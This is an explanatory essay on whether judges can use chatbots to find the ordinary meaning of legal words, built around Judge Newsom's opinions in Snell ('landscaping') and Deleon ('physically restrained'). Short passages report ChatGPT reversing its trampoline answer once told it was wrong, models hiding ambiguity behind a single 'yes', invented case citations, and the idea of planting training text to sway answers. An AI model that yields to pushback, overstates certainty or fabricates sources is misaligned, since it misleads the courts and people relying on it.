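# Language models as sources of ordinary meaning, compared with judges and surveys

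## What ordinary meaning is and how agreement with it is measured

Courts often have to decide whether an everyday word in a legal document covers facts that its drafters never considered. James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, sank a trampoline into a client's backyard, and the father of a girl who got hurt on it later sued him. Snell's liability insurance covered only injuries arising from "landscaping", which the policy did not define. Whether the insurer had to defend him seemed to depend on whether installing a trampoline is landscaping. According to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the trial judge looked for the word's common, everyday meaning, and the parties kept arguing about it on appeal.

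Judges ask this kind of question because contracts and laws address people who mostly have no legal training. Judge Kevin Newsom, who wrote a separate opinion in the Snell appeal, started from the premise that such people understand and apply rules every day. Words in a contract, statute or constitution should therefore have their ordinary meaning unless something clearly signals a specialized one. He also suggested that judges might ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT what words ordinarily mean. Some American judges have since done so, and researchers have compared the chatbots' answers with those of lay readers, lawyers and courts.

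Ordinary meaning is what a legal text would convey to ordinary speakers of the language, as distinct from a technical legal sense. Basile (2024), in *Ordinary Meaning and Plain Meaning*, defines it similarly but refers to a reasonable user of English instead of the ordinary speaker. He distinguishes it from plain meaning, which is a judgment that the text alone makes its message clear. "Landscaping" has an ordinary meaning, but whether it covers a trampoline may be far from plain. Basile observes that courts use the two phrases interchangeably. Some researchers who test chatbots also write "plain meaning" for what ordinary readers take a text to mean.

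*Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation* reports that American courts inherited the rule from English judges, who used a similar one to read acts of Parliament. The rule is important today largely because of textualism, the theory that judges should interpret a law in line with what its text would communicate to an ordinary or reasonable reader. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, find that textualism plays a role in virtually every statutory case the Supreme Court now decides. The rule has limits, since a term such as "habeas corpus" has no everyday counterpart and polling the public about it would be pointless. Words also keep the meaning they had when the text was adopted, so how people read a 1964 statute today is imperfect evidence of what it means.

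### How judges have looked for it

According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), judges usually start from armchair intuition, their own sense of the language, and then support it with hypothetical cases and dictionaries. Intuition is free and quick, but it comes from one speaker with a legal education, who may not be able to explain it to anyone else.

Dictionaries bring in evidence from other speakers. At Merriam-Webster, as Newsom describes in his Eleventh Circuit opinion, editors spend a couple of hours a day reading published material and mark new words and usages for a database of more than 70 million words. A definer reads the citations and decides how to write the entry. The entry gives the senses a word can have, but it seldom settles which of them a particular sentence uses or whether a borderline object falls within one. A judge who consults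 several dictionaries also has to choose among them. Justice Clarence Thomas rejected a dictionary definition in *Diaz v. United States* (2024), reasoning that surrounding context informs a word's meaning, though Waldon and colleagues point out that he relied on other definitions later in the same opinion. They also cite a count showing that in 45% of Supreme Court opinions that use a legal dictionary, the justices look up the same term in an ordinary dictionary too. That habit suggests that the everyday and technical senses are not always kept separate in practice.

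Canons of construction are rules of thumb for reading legal sentences. Under the canon *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like those the list names, so a lease that forbids "dogs, cats and other animals" more plausibly covers a rabbit than a beehive. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn complained in 1950 that a judge could find two opposing canons for virtually any appellate case. Martínez (2025) takes this criticism as the starting point for an experiment in *Traditional and Computational Canons*. Before she became a justice, Amy Coney Barrett wrote that whether canons capture patterns of ordinary usage is an empirical question, and that the textualist case for them weakens if they do not. The evidence so far is mixed. Surveys suggest that *ejusdem generis* matches how people read lists, but a group of linguists told the Supreme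 Court that phrases of the form "not A or B" are ambiguous, although a canon assigns them a single reading.

If usage is an empirical matter, a judge can study it in a corpus, which is a searchable electronic collection of real text. Corpus linguistics is the study of language through such collections. Lee and Mouritsen (2018), in *Judging Ordinary Meaning*, argue that a question about ordinary meaning is a question about which sense of a word is most likely in a given linguistic context, and that corpus searches can help answer it. Lee, then a justice of the Utah Supreme Court, had already used the method in 2011 to interpret "custody" in a federal statute, and dozens of judges have since used or looked to it. Critics reply that whoever compiles a corpus has considerable discretion over what it includes. A collection heavy with newspapers and official documents may reflect how educated people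 write more than how most people talk.

Surveys measure ordinary meaning by asking readers directly how they understand a text. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested this method at the argument in *Facebook v. Duguid* (December 8, 2020, according to SCOTUSblog). The case was about what counts as an "automatic telephone dialing system" under a 1991 statute. In the transcript quoted by Waldon and colleagues, Roberts asked whether, if the Court was looking for the most natural meaning to an ordinary speaker, the most useful method would be to "take a poll of 100 ordinary—ordinary speakers of English." According to Waldon and colleagues, some of the justices first looked to survey evidence of ordinary meaning in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). That case concerned a sentencing law for defendants who do "not have" A, B and C, which can mean either that a defendant lacks all three or that he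 lacks the full combination. A team of law professors and linguists had asked ordinary Americans to interpret phrases with the same structure. Barrett referred to the results at argument, and Justice Neil Gorsuch cited them in dissent.

Tobia, Egbert and Lee (2023), in *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, used *Pulsifer* as a case study and proposed that textualists sometimes combine dictionaries, canons and intuition with corpora and surveys, so that the weakness of one tool need not decide the case. Newsom likes the survey method in principle but calls it wildly impractical, because judges and lawyers have neither the time nor the money to poll the public. Grove (2022), in *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"*, objects more fundamentally that ordinary meaning can be a legal concept and not simply a fact for surveys to find. For those who accept surveys as evidence, a chatbot is attractive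 because it might produce something like a survey's result in a few seconds at almost no cost. Whether it does depends partly on how such programs work.

### Language models and chatbots

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability, called the token probability, for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "For a long time I went to bed", in an example from Waldon and colleagues, a good model gives "early" a high probability and "crackers" a low one. The model starts with random numerical settings, called weights, and its predictions are poor. Training runs the model on real text and adjusts the weights so that the words that came next get higher probabilities. Large models have billions of weights and are trained on trillions of such examples.

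This stage produces a base model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text. It continues a document and does not reliably answer questions. When Waldon and colleagues asked OpenAI's base model davinci-002 for a haiku about a university football team, it produced a line about winning entries receiving a free pass to the next game, as though the request came from a page announcing a contest. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote the haiku. Part of the difference comes from instruction tuning, which is further training on many examples of requests and suitable replies that teaches a base model to answer questions and follow requests. Developers usually also use ratings to train the model to give replies that human or automated raters prefer. Some then build a reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

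A chatbot is such a model with an interface. The prompt is the text given to the model, including the question and any instructions. In a chatbot, it also contains instructions from the developer that the user never sees. A judge who simply asks what "landscaping" means, or whether a trampoline counts, is making a direct query.

The model computes a probability for each possible next token. Software then usually draws one at random in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. For a temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, with nothing else possible. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay the same, and the software chooses "yes" about 70 times in 100. At *T* = 0.5,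 they become 0.49 and 0.09 before rescaling, and it chooses "yes" about 84 times in 100. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing "yes" approaches 1.

Researchers can collect a model's answer by reading the words it prints or by looking at the probabilities behind the first word. Purushothama and colleagues add up the token probabilities for the various capitalizations of "yes", do the same for "no", and treat the totals as the model's judgment. The totals show when the two answers are nearly tied, which the printed word would hide. The researchers do not assume that a high token probability means the model is confident in any human sense.

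### Lay readers, lawyers and courts

Judging whether a chatbot's answer is correct requires a standard of comparison. Researchers have used lay readers' answers, lawyers' answers and court rulings, and a model can agree with one of these while disagreeing with another.

The lay majority is the answer that more than half of the non-lawyers surveyed gave on an item. It is the best comparison for this doctrine, which concerns ordinary speakers. The lawyer majority is the answer that more than half of the lawyers surveyed gave on the same item. Lawyers are ordinary speakers too, but they may know how courts have read similar clauses, and their answers may reflect both how they use the words and how they expect a court to rule. Purushothama and colleagues therefore say that testing a model against legal experts may be useful for other purposes but would not fit an inquiry into ordinary meaning.

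A court's holding is further removed from usage. An earlier decision may bind the judges, or another part of the contract may settle the dispute before they reach the contested word, as happened in Snell's case. A model that fails to predict such a ruling may still have read the word as most people would. Contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, is also a risk. Published opinions are easy to find online, so a model that agrees with a court may be reproducing an opinion it was trained on. Martínez gave the same 180 disputes to lawyers and non-lawyers and compared both groups' answers with the court's ruling in each, which shows where the three differ. He also checked whether the models' knowledge of the cases explained their results.

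### Whether the answer stays the same

A judge who gets a "yes" from a chatbot has reason to wonder whether the next judge will get one too. There are three ways to check. The first is to give the same model the identical prompt again. If the answer changes, the likely cause is chance in the choice of words, which a lower temperature will reduce. The second is to ask the same question in different words. A prompt variant is a rewording or reformatting meant to leave the prompt's content unchanged, such as ending a question with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Purushothama and colleagues also ask whether a policyholder is *not* covered, in which case a consistent model has to reverse its answer. The third is to give the original prompt to another company's model, which has different weights, training data and tuning.

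Newsom, in his Eleventh Circuit opinion, recommended checks of all these kinds. He suggested that users might repeat a question and note the percentage of answers that agree, try several prompts and report them, and query more than one model. A model can pass one check and fail another. At temperature zero, for example, it may give the same reply a thousand times but change it when someone swaps the order of "yes" and "no". Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a program that answered "yes" to every question would be perfectly stable under repetition. Purushothama and colleagues treat stability under rewording and agreement with lay readers as separate requirements, and would rule out a model that fails either.

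### Measuring agreement

Suppose that 100 lay readers are asked whether laying a garden path is landscaping, and 60 answer "yes" and 40 "no". A model asked the same question 100 times at temperature zero answers "yes" every time. The model matches the lay majority, but a judge who saw only its answers would not learn that 40% of the readers disagreed. This can matter a great deal to a court, because a divided public may be a sign that the word is ambiguous. The poll is also uncertain. With 100 people and a 60 to 40 result, the usual margin of error is nearly ten percentage points either way, so the public could be split almost evenly.

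Now add three more jobs to the invented survey and record the model's token probability for "yes" on each.

| Invented job | Lay readers answering "yes" | Model's token probability for "yes" | Model's printed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a hedge | 80% | 0.95 | yes |
| Laying a path | 60% | 0.75 | yes |
| Putting up a swing set | 40% | 0.85 | yes |
| Repairing a gutter | 20% | 0.65 | yes |

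The model matches the lay majority on two of the four jobs. Its probabilities are too high by 15 points for the hedge and the path and by 45 points for the swing set and the gutter, so the average gap is 30 points.

R-squared is the share of the variation in the human answers that the model's scores account for. The calculation starts with the straight line that best predicts the human percentages from the model's scores. For the four jobs, in the order of the table, that line predicts 74%, 42%, 58% and 26%. The squared errors of these predictions add up to 720, compared with 2,000 for predicting the average, 50%, for every job. R-squared is therefore 1 − 720/2,000, or 0.64. The correlation, a related measure that runs from −1 to 1, is 0.8, and with a single set of scores its square is R-squared.

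A model that said "yes" to everything still had an R-squared of 0.64, which looks respectable. R-squared measures how closely the model's scores rise and fall with the human percentages. A constant lean toward "yes" doesn't lower it, because the fitted line corrects for the lean, but a judge reading the printed answers doesn't get that correction. A study that reports only R-squared can therefore make a model look more useful to a court than it would be. Reporting only how often the model matches the majority can also mislead, because it can overlook information in the model's probabilities.

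The proportion of matches also needs a baseline, the score that a program would earn by always giving the more common answer. If the lay majority says "yes" on 70 items out of 100, a program that always answers "yes" scores 70%, and a model that scores 72% beats it by two items. In the table, half the majorities are "yes" and half are "no", so the baseline is 50%, the same as the model's score. The model can also be compared with individual people. A lay reader picked at random would agree with the majority 80% of the time on the hedge, 60% on the path, and 70% on average over the four jobs.

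## Snell: a judge asks chatbots about "landscaping"

James Snell, the landscaper who sank the trampoline, ran Outdoor Expressions in Fairhope, Alabama. The Weston family hired him for a backyard project that included pruning trees, planting shrubs, laying sod and setting up sprinklers. They also wanted a trampoline level with the ground, which according to Snell they thought would be sturdier and look better than one on legs. The Eleventh Circuit recounts that he dug a pit and a drainage trench, installed a drain, a pipe and a pump, and built concrete block walls to hold up the sides, with a wooden cap for appearance. He then assembled the trampoline and lowered it into the pit. Someone could reasonably call the digging and wall-building landscaping, but not the assembly of the trampoline.

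A few years later, Matthew Burton sued the Westons after his daughter fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wooden board around it. He complained that the trampoline had no padding or netting. He then added the manufacturer and Snell as defendants, accusing Snell of installing the trampoline negligently or wantonly. Snell reported the lawsuit to his insurer, United Specialty, which refused in January 2021 to defend him.

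A clause added to Snell's general liability policy limited coverage to the operations listed in a schedule, and the only entry was "Insured performs landscaping." United argued that the injury arose from assembling and installing a trampoline, and that this was not landscaping. Snell sued, and the trial judge sided with the insurer, partly because, in the judge's view, even the definitions Snell had supplied did not cover trampolines.

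### The ground of the ruling

Snell's application for the policy asked, "[d]o you do any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection?" He checked "No". Nobody disputed that a trampoline is recreational equipment. An Alabama statute requires courts to read an insurance contract together with any application that is part of the policy, and the Alabama Supreme Court has held that the application always counts as part of it. Federal judges applying Alabama law have to accept that reading.

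Judge Elizabeth Branch, who wrote the three-judge panel's opinion, assumed in Snell's favor that "landscaping" was ambiguous and that "arises from" had a broad meaning. Snell still lost, because he had told the insurer on his application form that he did not do this kind of work. The court affirmed the judgment on May 28, 2024, without deciding what "landscaping" means. It therefore did not contradict what the chatbots had said about the word, although Insurance Journal's *Is Trampoline Job Landscape Work?* suggested a disagreement with the headline "AI Says Yes. 11th Circuit Says It's Not Covered".

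The case's only discussion of chatbots is in Judge Newsom's concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. He joined the court's opinion in full, but neither of his colleagues joined his, and it does not bind later courts. He wrote it because he had spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on the word "landscaping" before he was satisfied that the case could be decided without it. He doubted, and still doubts, that the Alabama court had read its own statute correctly. The statute has no comma before "which is part of the policy", so he takes it to cover only applications that the parties made part of the contract. On that reading, the meaning of "landscaping" might have decided the case.

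### From dictionaries to ChatGPT

Newsom began with dictionaries, whose definitions differed. Webster's defined landscaping by changes to the plant cover, which would exclude a concrete wall. Oxford's definition included ornamental features and changes to the contours of the land, as long as the aim was aesthetic. Wikipedia, which Snell had cited in his brief, covered "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land", which would include nearly anything a contractor does outdoors.

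He looked for a single test that would explain the word but found none. If the improvement had to be natural, walkways and accent lights would not count, though he thought they did. If it had to be for looks, regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement would not count either. He had once regraded his own yard and was sure at the time that he was landscaping.

Next he looked at photographs of Snell's work, one of the empty pit with its retaining wall and one of the finished trampoline. Nothing in them looked like landscaping to him, but he could not say why, and he did not want to decide a case on a gut reaction. So he wondered aloud how ChatGPT would answer, and one of his clerks typed, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?"

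ChatGPT defined landscaping as altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes". Its examples included planting trees and grass and installing "paths, fences, water features". Newsom found this sensible, and it matched his impression that people use the word for more than planting, and for practical changes as well as decorative ones. To avoid accepting the definition merely because he already agreed with it, he then asked, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" The reply began, "Yes, installing an in-ground trampoline can be considered a part of landscaping", and explained that a trampoline changes how an outdoor space looks and works.

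He put the same two questions to Bard, a Google chatbot that the company had replaced with Gemini by the time the opinion came out. Bard's general definition was similar but longer, and its examples included building a retaining wall. Its answer about the trampoline was a small table with a "yes" under a broad definition of landscaping and a "no" under a narrow one limited to vegetation, along with a comment that the question had no right or wrong answer.

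Newsom reports that both models' answers indicated that Snell's work "just might be landscaping", and he lists the pit, the retaining wall, the mat and the wooden cap. That is a generous summary of Bard's answer. It also covers more than the second question, in which his clerk asked only about "installing an in-ground trampoline" and didn't mention the wall or the cap. Neither question mentioned an insurance policy.

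*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) classifies ways language models can hide uncertainty and uses the case as an example. It treats ChatGPT's "yes" as an unqualified conclusion about a word with several possible senses. This seems slightly unfair, as "can be considered a part of" is a hedge. But ChatGPT's explanation supported only "yes" and left out the narrower sense that Bard gave. A judge who had consulted only ChatGPT would not have learned from it that the answer depended entirely on the definition.

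### The argument from training text

Newsom thinks the best reason to consult language models is their training data. He argues that the ordinary-meaning rule is about "how people talk", and Supreme Court opinions since the 1890s have appealed to "common language" and "common speech". Language models, he notes, learn from an enormous amount of text written by all sorts of people. He cites a figure of 400 to 500 billion words for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and thinks the sources range from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. Much of the text used to train many models comes from Common Crawl, a collection of samples from websites.

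Newsom describes what a model learns from this text as a statistical "map" of how people use language. He concludes that a model can make useful predictions about how ordinary people use words in everyday life. For "landscaping", he expects the map to draw on professional web pages, do-it-yourself sites, news stories, advertisements, government records, blogs and general chatter.

He admits that he is not entirely sure what the companies train on, and he believes it is nearly impossible to tell which text lies behind a particular answer. Even so, he suggests that the training text may be the best imperfect collection available. Huge numbers of people write things that end up online, in many different settings, and he sees little reason to worry that their choice of words would skew the record. The last point is doubtful for some of the sources he names. A contractor's website is an advertisement,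 and the contractor has a reason to describe the trade broadly.

All this text is clearly relevant to how people use words, but a chatbot's answer may not summarize that use. A model learns what people tend to write around the word "landscaping", but it also learns what they tend to write after a question about the word's meaning, which online is often a definition. The replies in Newsom's appendix suggest that the chatbots may have repeated a definition they had learned. ChatGPT's and Bard's definitions both contain the phrase "the visible features of an area of land", as does the Wikipedia definition from Snell's brief. The overlap doesn't prove that either model was repeating Wikipedia, but it is what we would expect if they had learned the definition and were not summarizing thousands of uses. Newsom had turned to a chatbot because dictionaries and encyclopedias hadn't resolved the question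 for him, but the answer he received may have been one of their definitions.

Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who advocate corpus linguistics, make a different objection in *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They argue that a very large collection of text can still be unrepresentative, and that OpenAI discloses too little about ChatGPT's sources for anyone to check. They add that even a perfectly representative collection would only show that the writers were ordinary people. The court would still need to know how often those people use "landscaping" for things that are functional rather than botanical, and Newsom gives no figures on that. His account also leaves out instruction tuning, which changes how a chatbot answers after it has learned from the web. There is also a larger dispute over whether a model's answer can count as evidence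 of usage at all.

### Context, cost and openness

Newsom also values the models' ability to use context, such as telling the bat in an attic from the bat that a baseball player swings. The example is sound but easy, because the two senses are unrelated. Snell's case was about how far one sense of "landscaping" extends, and Newsom's queries gave the models almost no context. Purushothama and colleagues later wrote a fuller version of the question, in which a contractor named John has insurance for claims arising from his "landscaping" work and a customer's daughter gets hurt on a trampoline he installed. The model must decide whether John is covered, given how ordinary speakers would understand the word. This is closer to what a court has to decide, although the invented facts differ a little from Snell's.

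Newsom's queries cost him nothing, while the online *Oxford English Dictionary* and the main legal databases require subscriptions. He hopes that cheap access will make interpretation more democratic, since ordinary people could run the same queries as judges. Lee and Egbert agree that chatbots are convenient but argue that convenience is no reason to trust their answers.

Newsom's claim about transparency is stronger. Judges who cite dictionaries rarely explain why they chose one definition over another, and cynics suspect them of picking the one that gives the result they want. Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner warned that some dictionaries are made hastily and cheaply. Newsom printed his questions and the complete replies, which is more than most judges disclose about their dictionary research. But he did not record which version of ChatGPT his clerk used or on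 what date, and Bard no longer existed under that name. A skeptical reader therefore cannot rerun his queries on the same models, though they can look up the page he cites in Webster's.

He also prefers chatbots to surveys and corpus searches, and thinks they don't necessarily give anyone the discretion that a corpus compiler has. But he explains in a footnote that AI companies refine the Common Crawl samples before training on them. Those companies therefore exercise discretion too, and they disclose less about it than the compilers of an academic corpus usually do.

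The judge could have objected to surveys on the ground that some answers to an online poll about "landscaping" might come from chatbots. Researchers often recruit survey respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Generative Interpretation* (2023), an article by law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman that he relies on throughout, cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of workers there use language models to complete tasks. However, the estimate comes from a study of tasks that involved producing text, and people have less reason to ask a chatbot for help with a yes-or-no question.

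### The risks he concedes

Newsom considers hallucination, a model's production of false statements, one of the most serious objections. He recalls the lawyer who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He expects the problem to shrink as the technology improves, and remarks that human lawyers also shade the facts. He also thinks hallucination matters less for questions about a word's general meaning than for questions with one specific answer. The opposite may be true, because anyone can expose an invented case by looking it up, but there is no simple way to check a chatbot's claim about how people use a word.

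He also takes seriously the concern that models miss offline speech. People in poor or rural communities are less likely to have internet access, so their usage may be underrepresented in the training data. He answers that some of the data started out on paper, and that dictionaries have the same gap because they depend on published writing. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers dictionaries, but a survey could reach people who publish nothing. His own test shows how the gap might matter. When he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it gave only the sled, but in the South and Midland of the United States the word can also mean a knitted cap. His court hears appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia, where the word in a contract might well mean the cap.

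A lawyer or judge could manipulate the result by trying several models or wordings and reporting only the helpful answer. Newsom replies that people can do this with dictionaries too, and that full disclosure of the research makes it harder. Disclosure works only if it includes the attempts that went the other way. Conflicting answers may be easy to produce. Purushothama and colleagues found that slight changes in a question's format could lead to "wildly different conclusions" and warned that interested parties could take advantage. Lee and Egbert got a reversal without changing the question. In *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, they describe asking ChatGPT whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. The first answer was "yes". After they told it that this was incorrect and asked again, it answered that installing one "typically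 does not" count.

Someone might also plant text in the training data to influence later answers. Newsom considers this nearly inconceivable, because a few planted pages would disappear among 400 billion words and because a model's training data stops at a cutoff date. He also thinks an AI company is unlikely to corrupt its own product to win one case, and that a judge could guard against tampering by asking several models. But few of those 400 billion words concern in-ground trampolines, so changing an answer about them might take much less text than the total suggests. Newsom's opinion can itself contaminate later answers, because it prints both questions and both sets of replies, and any model trained since May 2024 may have learned from it.

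Finally, Newsom asks whether all this leads to robot judges, and says no. He thinks no judge should ask a model what a word means and then mechanically apply the answer to the facts. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) mentions a lawyer who has tried something close to robot judging. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, has fed entire case files to Anthropic's chatbot Claude and asked it to write judicial opinions.

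### A modest proposal and a missing survey

He proposes that judges *consider* whether chatbots might supply extra data points to weigh alongside dictionaries, canons and the surrounding text. His verdict on whether the models are useful is "a pretty firm 'maybe'". He sets aside technical terms. Old texts are also difficult, he says, because he does not know of a way to restrict a model to the usage of 1787 or 1964. Snell's policy dated from 2017, so the problem hardly arose. Later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked chatbots about the phrase "physically restrained", this time repeating the query.

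The most important limit is on what a judge should ask. Newsom now thinks he should have asked only for the meaning of "landscaping" and that the trampoline question may have been a mistake. A model, like a dictionary, should help a judge understand a word and leave its application to the judge. This division is sensible, but it removes much of the chatbot's appeal, because the reply to the trampoline question came closest to an answer. The reply about the word's general meaning covered paths, fences, water features and unspecified "other elements". Like the dictionaries, it didn't settle whether a trampoline is one of those elements.

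He also suggests repeating a question and noting the percentage of replies that agree. Lee and Egbert asked the trampoline question 100 times. ChatGPT's answer was some version of "yes" 68 times, "no" 18 times, and 14 times that the work could be landscaping under certain conditions. A judge who asked once would have had about one chance in three of getting something other than a "yes". The 68% describes how much one chatbot's replies vary, and it might be the same whatever share of the public would call the work landscaping.

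Searches found no survey that asked lay readers the trampoline question. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reprints the question about John the contractor as an illustration, without human answers. According to Reason's *Corpus Linguistics, LLM AIs, and the Future of Ordinary Meaning*, Lee and Egbert searched for evidence of how people commonly use "landscaping" and whether they use it when writing about installing in-ground trampolines. Such a search can show what writers called the job, but not how many readers would accept the label if asked. People may also have seldom needed a name for it.

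There is therefore no majority answer from ordinary people to compare with ChatGPT's "yes" or Bard's "it depends". Anyone designing a survey to get one would have to decide two things that Newsom's queries left open: whether to ask about the trampoline alone or also about the pit, the drains and the retaining wall, and whether to tell people that an insurance claim depends on the answer.

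## Deleon: thirty answers on "physically restrained"

About three months after Snell, Judge Newsom asked chatbots another question, about a phrase that could lengthen a prison sentence. Judge Rosenbaum (2024) describes the crime in her opinion for the Eleventh Circuit panel in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon went to the counter of a convenience store, asked for cigarettes and handed the cashier $10. When the cashier opened the register, Deleon pointed a handgun at him. The cashier gave him all the money, then added $40 worth of postage stamps when Deleon kept signaling for more. The robbery lasted about one minute, and nothing in the record indicates that Deleon touched the cashier.

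A jury convicted Deleon of robbery and of brandishing a firearm. The federal sentencing guidelines give each offense a level, and a higher level means a longer recommended sentence. Robbery starts at level 20, and the guideline adds two levels "if any person was physically restrained" to help the robber commit the crime or escape. The trial judge added them, finding that the gun had kept the cashier where he stood. Deleon received 51 months for the robbery and 84 months for brandishing the gun. He appealed, arguing that if pointing a gun counts as physical restraint, nearly every armed robber will get the extra levels.

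### A precedent that all three judges doubted

A panel of the Eleventh Circuit must follow the court's earlier decisions until the Supreme Court or the full Eleventh Circuit overrules them. The guideline's official commentary defined physical restraint as forcible restraint, "such as by being tied, bound, or locked up". In its first decision on the guideline, *United States v. Jones* (1994), the court treated these as examples rather than limits and held that a robber physically restrains people if he leaves them no alternative but to comply. In 2013 the court applied this rule to a bank robber who had only pretended to have a gun in his pocket.

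A 2023 opinion suggested in passing that the case would be closer if a robber just pointed a gun across a counter, took the money and left, which is almost exactly what Deleon had done. Rosenbaum still concluded that the rule covered Deleon, because nobody in the cashier's position would have thought they could refuse. The panel affirmed the sentence on September 5, 2024.

All three judges thought the rule was wrong. In a concurrence that Judge Abudu joined, Rosenbaum argued that a physical restraint has to act on the body, and that if fear were enough, the word "physically" would add nothing. Newsom agreed in a separate concurrence and wanted the full court to overrule Jones. He thought the chatbots' answers supported his reading and so conflicted with how the Eleventh Circuit had used the phrase for thirty years.

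The answers were consistent with how some courts use the phrase. Rosenbaum counted at least five other federal appeals courts that required more than pointing a gun and giving an order, and four that read the phrase broadly, as hers did. Another court weighed five factors. Any definition a chatbot gave would therefore have agreed with some courts and disagreed with others, so the case is weak evidence of whether models follow legal usage. Despite the panel's criticism, the Eleventh Circuit (2025) kept the broad reading in a later robbery case, repeating that the extra levels do not require physical contact.

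### Looking up two words at once

Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defines "physically restrained". Dictionaries mostly define single words, because there are far too many possible pairs to cover. Judges therefore look up each word and combine the definitions. Rosenbaum found that "restrain" means to restrict, limit or confine, and that "physically" means with regard to the body. Newsom thought this worked well enough here but pointed out that it fails for other phrases, such as "white noise", which could mean a loud shout the color of snow if the definitions in his old Webster's were combined.

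He expects chatbots to help with such phrases because a model learns from words used together. It can distinguish a teacher who "passed out" an assignment from one who "passed out" on the floor without needing a dictionary entry for the phrase.

Even when a phrase's meaning comes entirely from its words, defining each word separately may not show how their meanings combine. Waldon and colleagues illustrate this with "verbally restrained". One news report used it for a senator whom Bernie Sanders had talked out of a fight, so words were the means of restraint. Another used it for a baseball pitcher who was careful about what he said, so speech was what he held back. Similarly, someone "physically restrained" may be held by physical means or may be limiting his own movements, as the cashier presumably did.

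Waldon and colleagues conclude that the phrase is ambiguous by itself but that its context in the guideline favors restraint by physical means. The preceding clause adds four levels if the robber "abducted" someone, and abduction is also something he does to a victim. Newsom's question to the chatbots included none of this context.

### Ten runs on each of three models

Newsom began by asking the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" It answered that the phrase refers to limiting someone's movement "by using physical force or some kind of device". This matched his impression and Rosenbaum's definition. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a similar answer. He then asked Claude again and got a shorter reply with fewer examples. The change unsettled him because definitions in a printed dictionary don't change within seconds. He later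 realized that he had repeated the question in the same chat, so the first exchange could have influenced the second answer.

On August 9, 2024, Newsom tried again more carefully. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the question ten times each, opening a new chat every time. The appendix to his concurrence prints all thirty answers, and the opinion names the models, which he had not done fully in Snell. Waldon and colleagues credit him for this but explain that nobody can reproduce the runs exactly, because the companies can change a model or its hidden instructions without notice. They add that by 2025 ChatGPT carried information from one chat to another by default, so a new chat was no longer guaranteed to be independent of earlier ones.

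All thirty answers described a limit on a person's movement and gave physical examples, such as holding someone down, handcuffs, ropes or a locked room. Every answer from ChatGPT and Claude included "physical force", "physical means" or "physical barriers". Gemini's answers included these phrases less regularly but gave the same kind of examples. Newsom concluded that, in the models' answers, physical restraint consistently required tangible force, applied by touch or with an object.

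The answers differed in length, wording and number of examples. Newsom considers these differences marginal, and most are, but one could matter in court. Four of Claude's ten answers included blocking a person's path, which requires no contact. Rosenbaum's review of other courts' decisions includes cases in which robbers pointed guns while blocking a victim's path or the doors of a bank. A judge in one of those cases might find support for calling this physical restraint in Claude's first answer but not in its second.

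None of the thirty answers mentions a gun, a weapon or a threat. Newsom had deliberately not asked whether Deleon restrained the cashier, in keeping with his view after Snell that a model should explain a term and leave the judge to apply it. He therefore had to infer from the examples that a gun threat falls outside the phrase. That inference is weaker than his summary suggests, because many of the answers say only that restraint "can include" their examples, which doesn't establish what it must include. The Jones court had faced the same problem with the examples "tied, bound, or locked up" and reached the opposite conclusion.

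Gemini's general definition even seems to favor the prosecution. All ten of its answers begin by describing movement "restricted by another person or object against their will", which would cover a cashier whom a robber keeps in place with a gun. The clearest support for Newsom came from an extra query that one of his clerks ran through OpenAI's Playground, which let him set the temperature to zero. The answer contrasted physical measures with "verbal commands or psychological tactics". One of Claude's ten answers drew a similar contrast with verbal commands.

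### Are repeated answers like different speakers?

Newsom gives two reasons why the variation stopped worrying him. The first is that chatbots usually run at a temperature above zero, so their wording changes by design. He could not find the temperature settings for the free chat services but inferred from the varying answers that they were above zero.

For his second reason, he imagines asking every living speaker of American English what "physically restrained" means. Their answers would differ in detail but share a "common core", which he takes to be the ordinary meaning. The chatbots' answers also varied slightly but shared a common core. Since the models learned from real people's language, he suggests that this variation reflects how people talk and may make the models better guides to ordinary meaning.

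The comparison has some merit for base models, because repeated draws from a model trained on many people's writing will partly reflect the differences among those people. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not base models, and their answers in the appendix do not look much like a crowd's. All ten of Gemini's answers begin with the same 19-word sentence, and all ten of Claude's begin with the same nine words. Newsom himself was confident that members of the public would not repeat one another word for word.

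Lowering the temperature also reduces the variation in a model's answers, without changing how much the public disagrees. To use this variation to measure disagreement among speakers, a judge would need evidence that it matches that disagreement at some temperature. Neither Newsom nor Waldon and colleagues report such a comparison.

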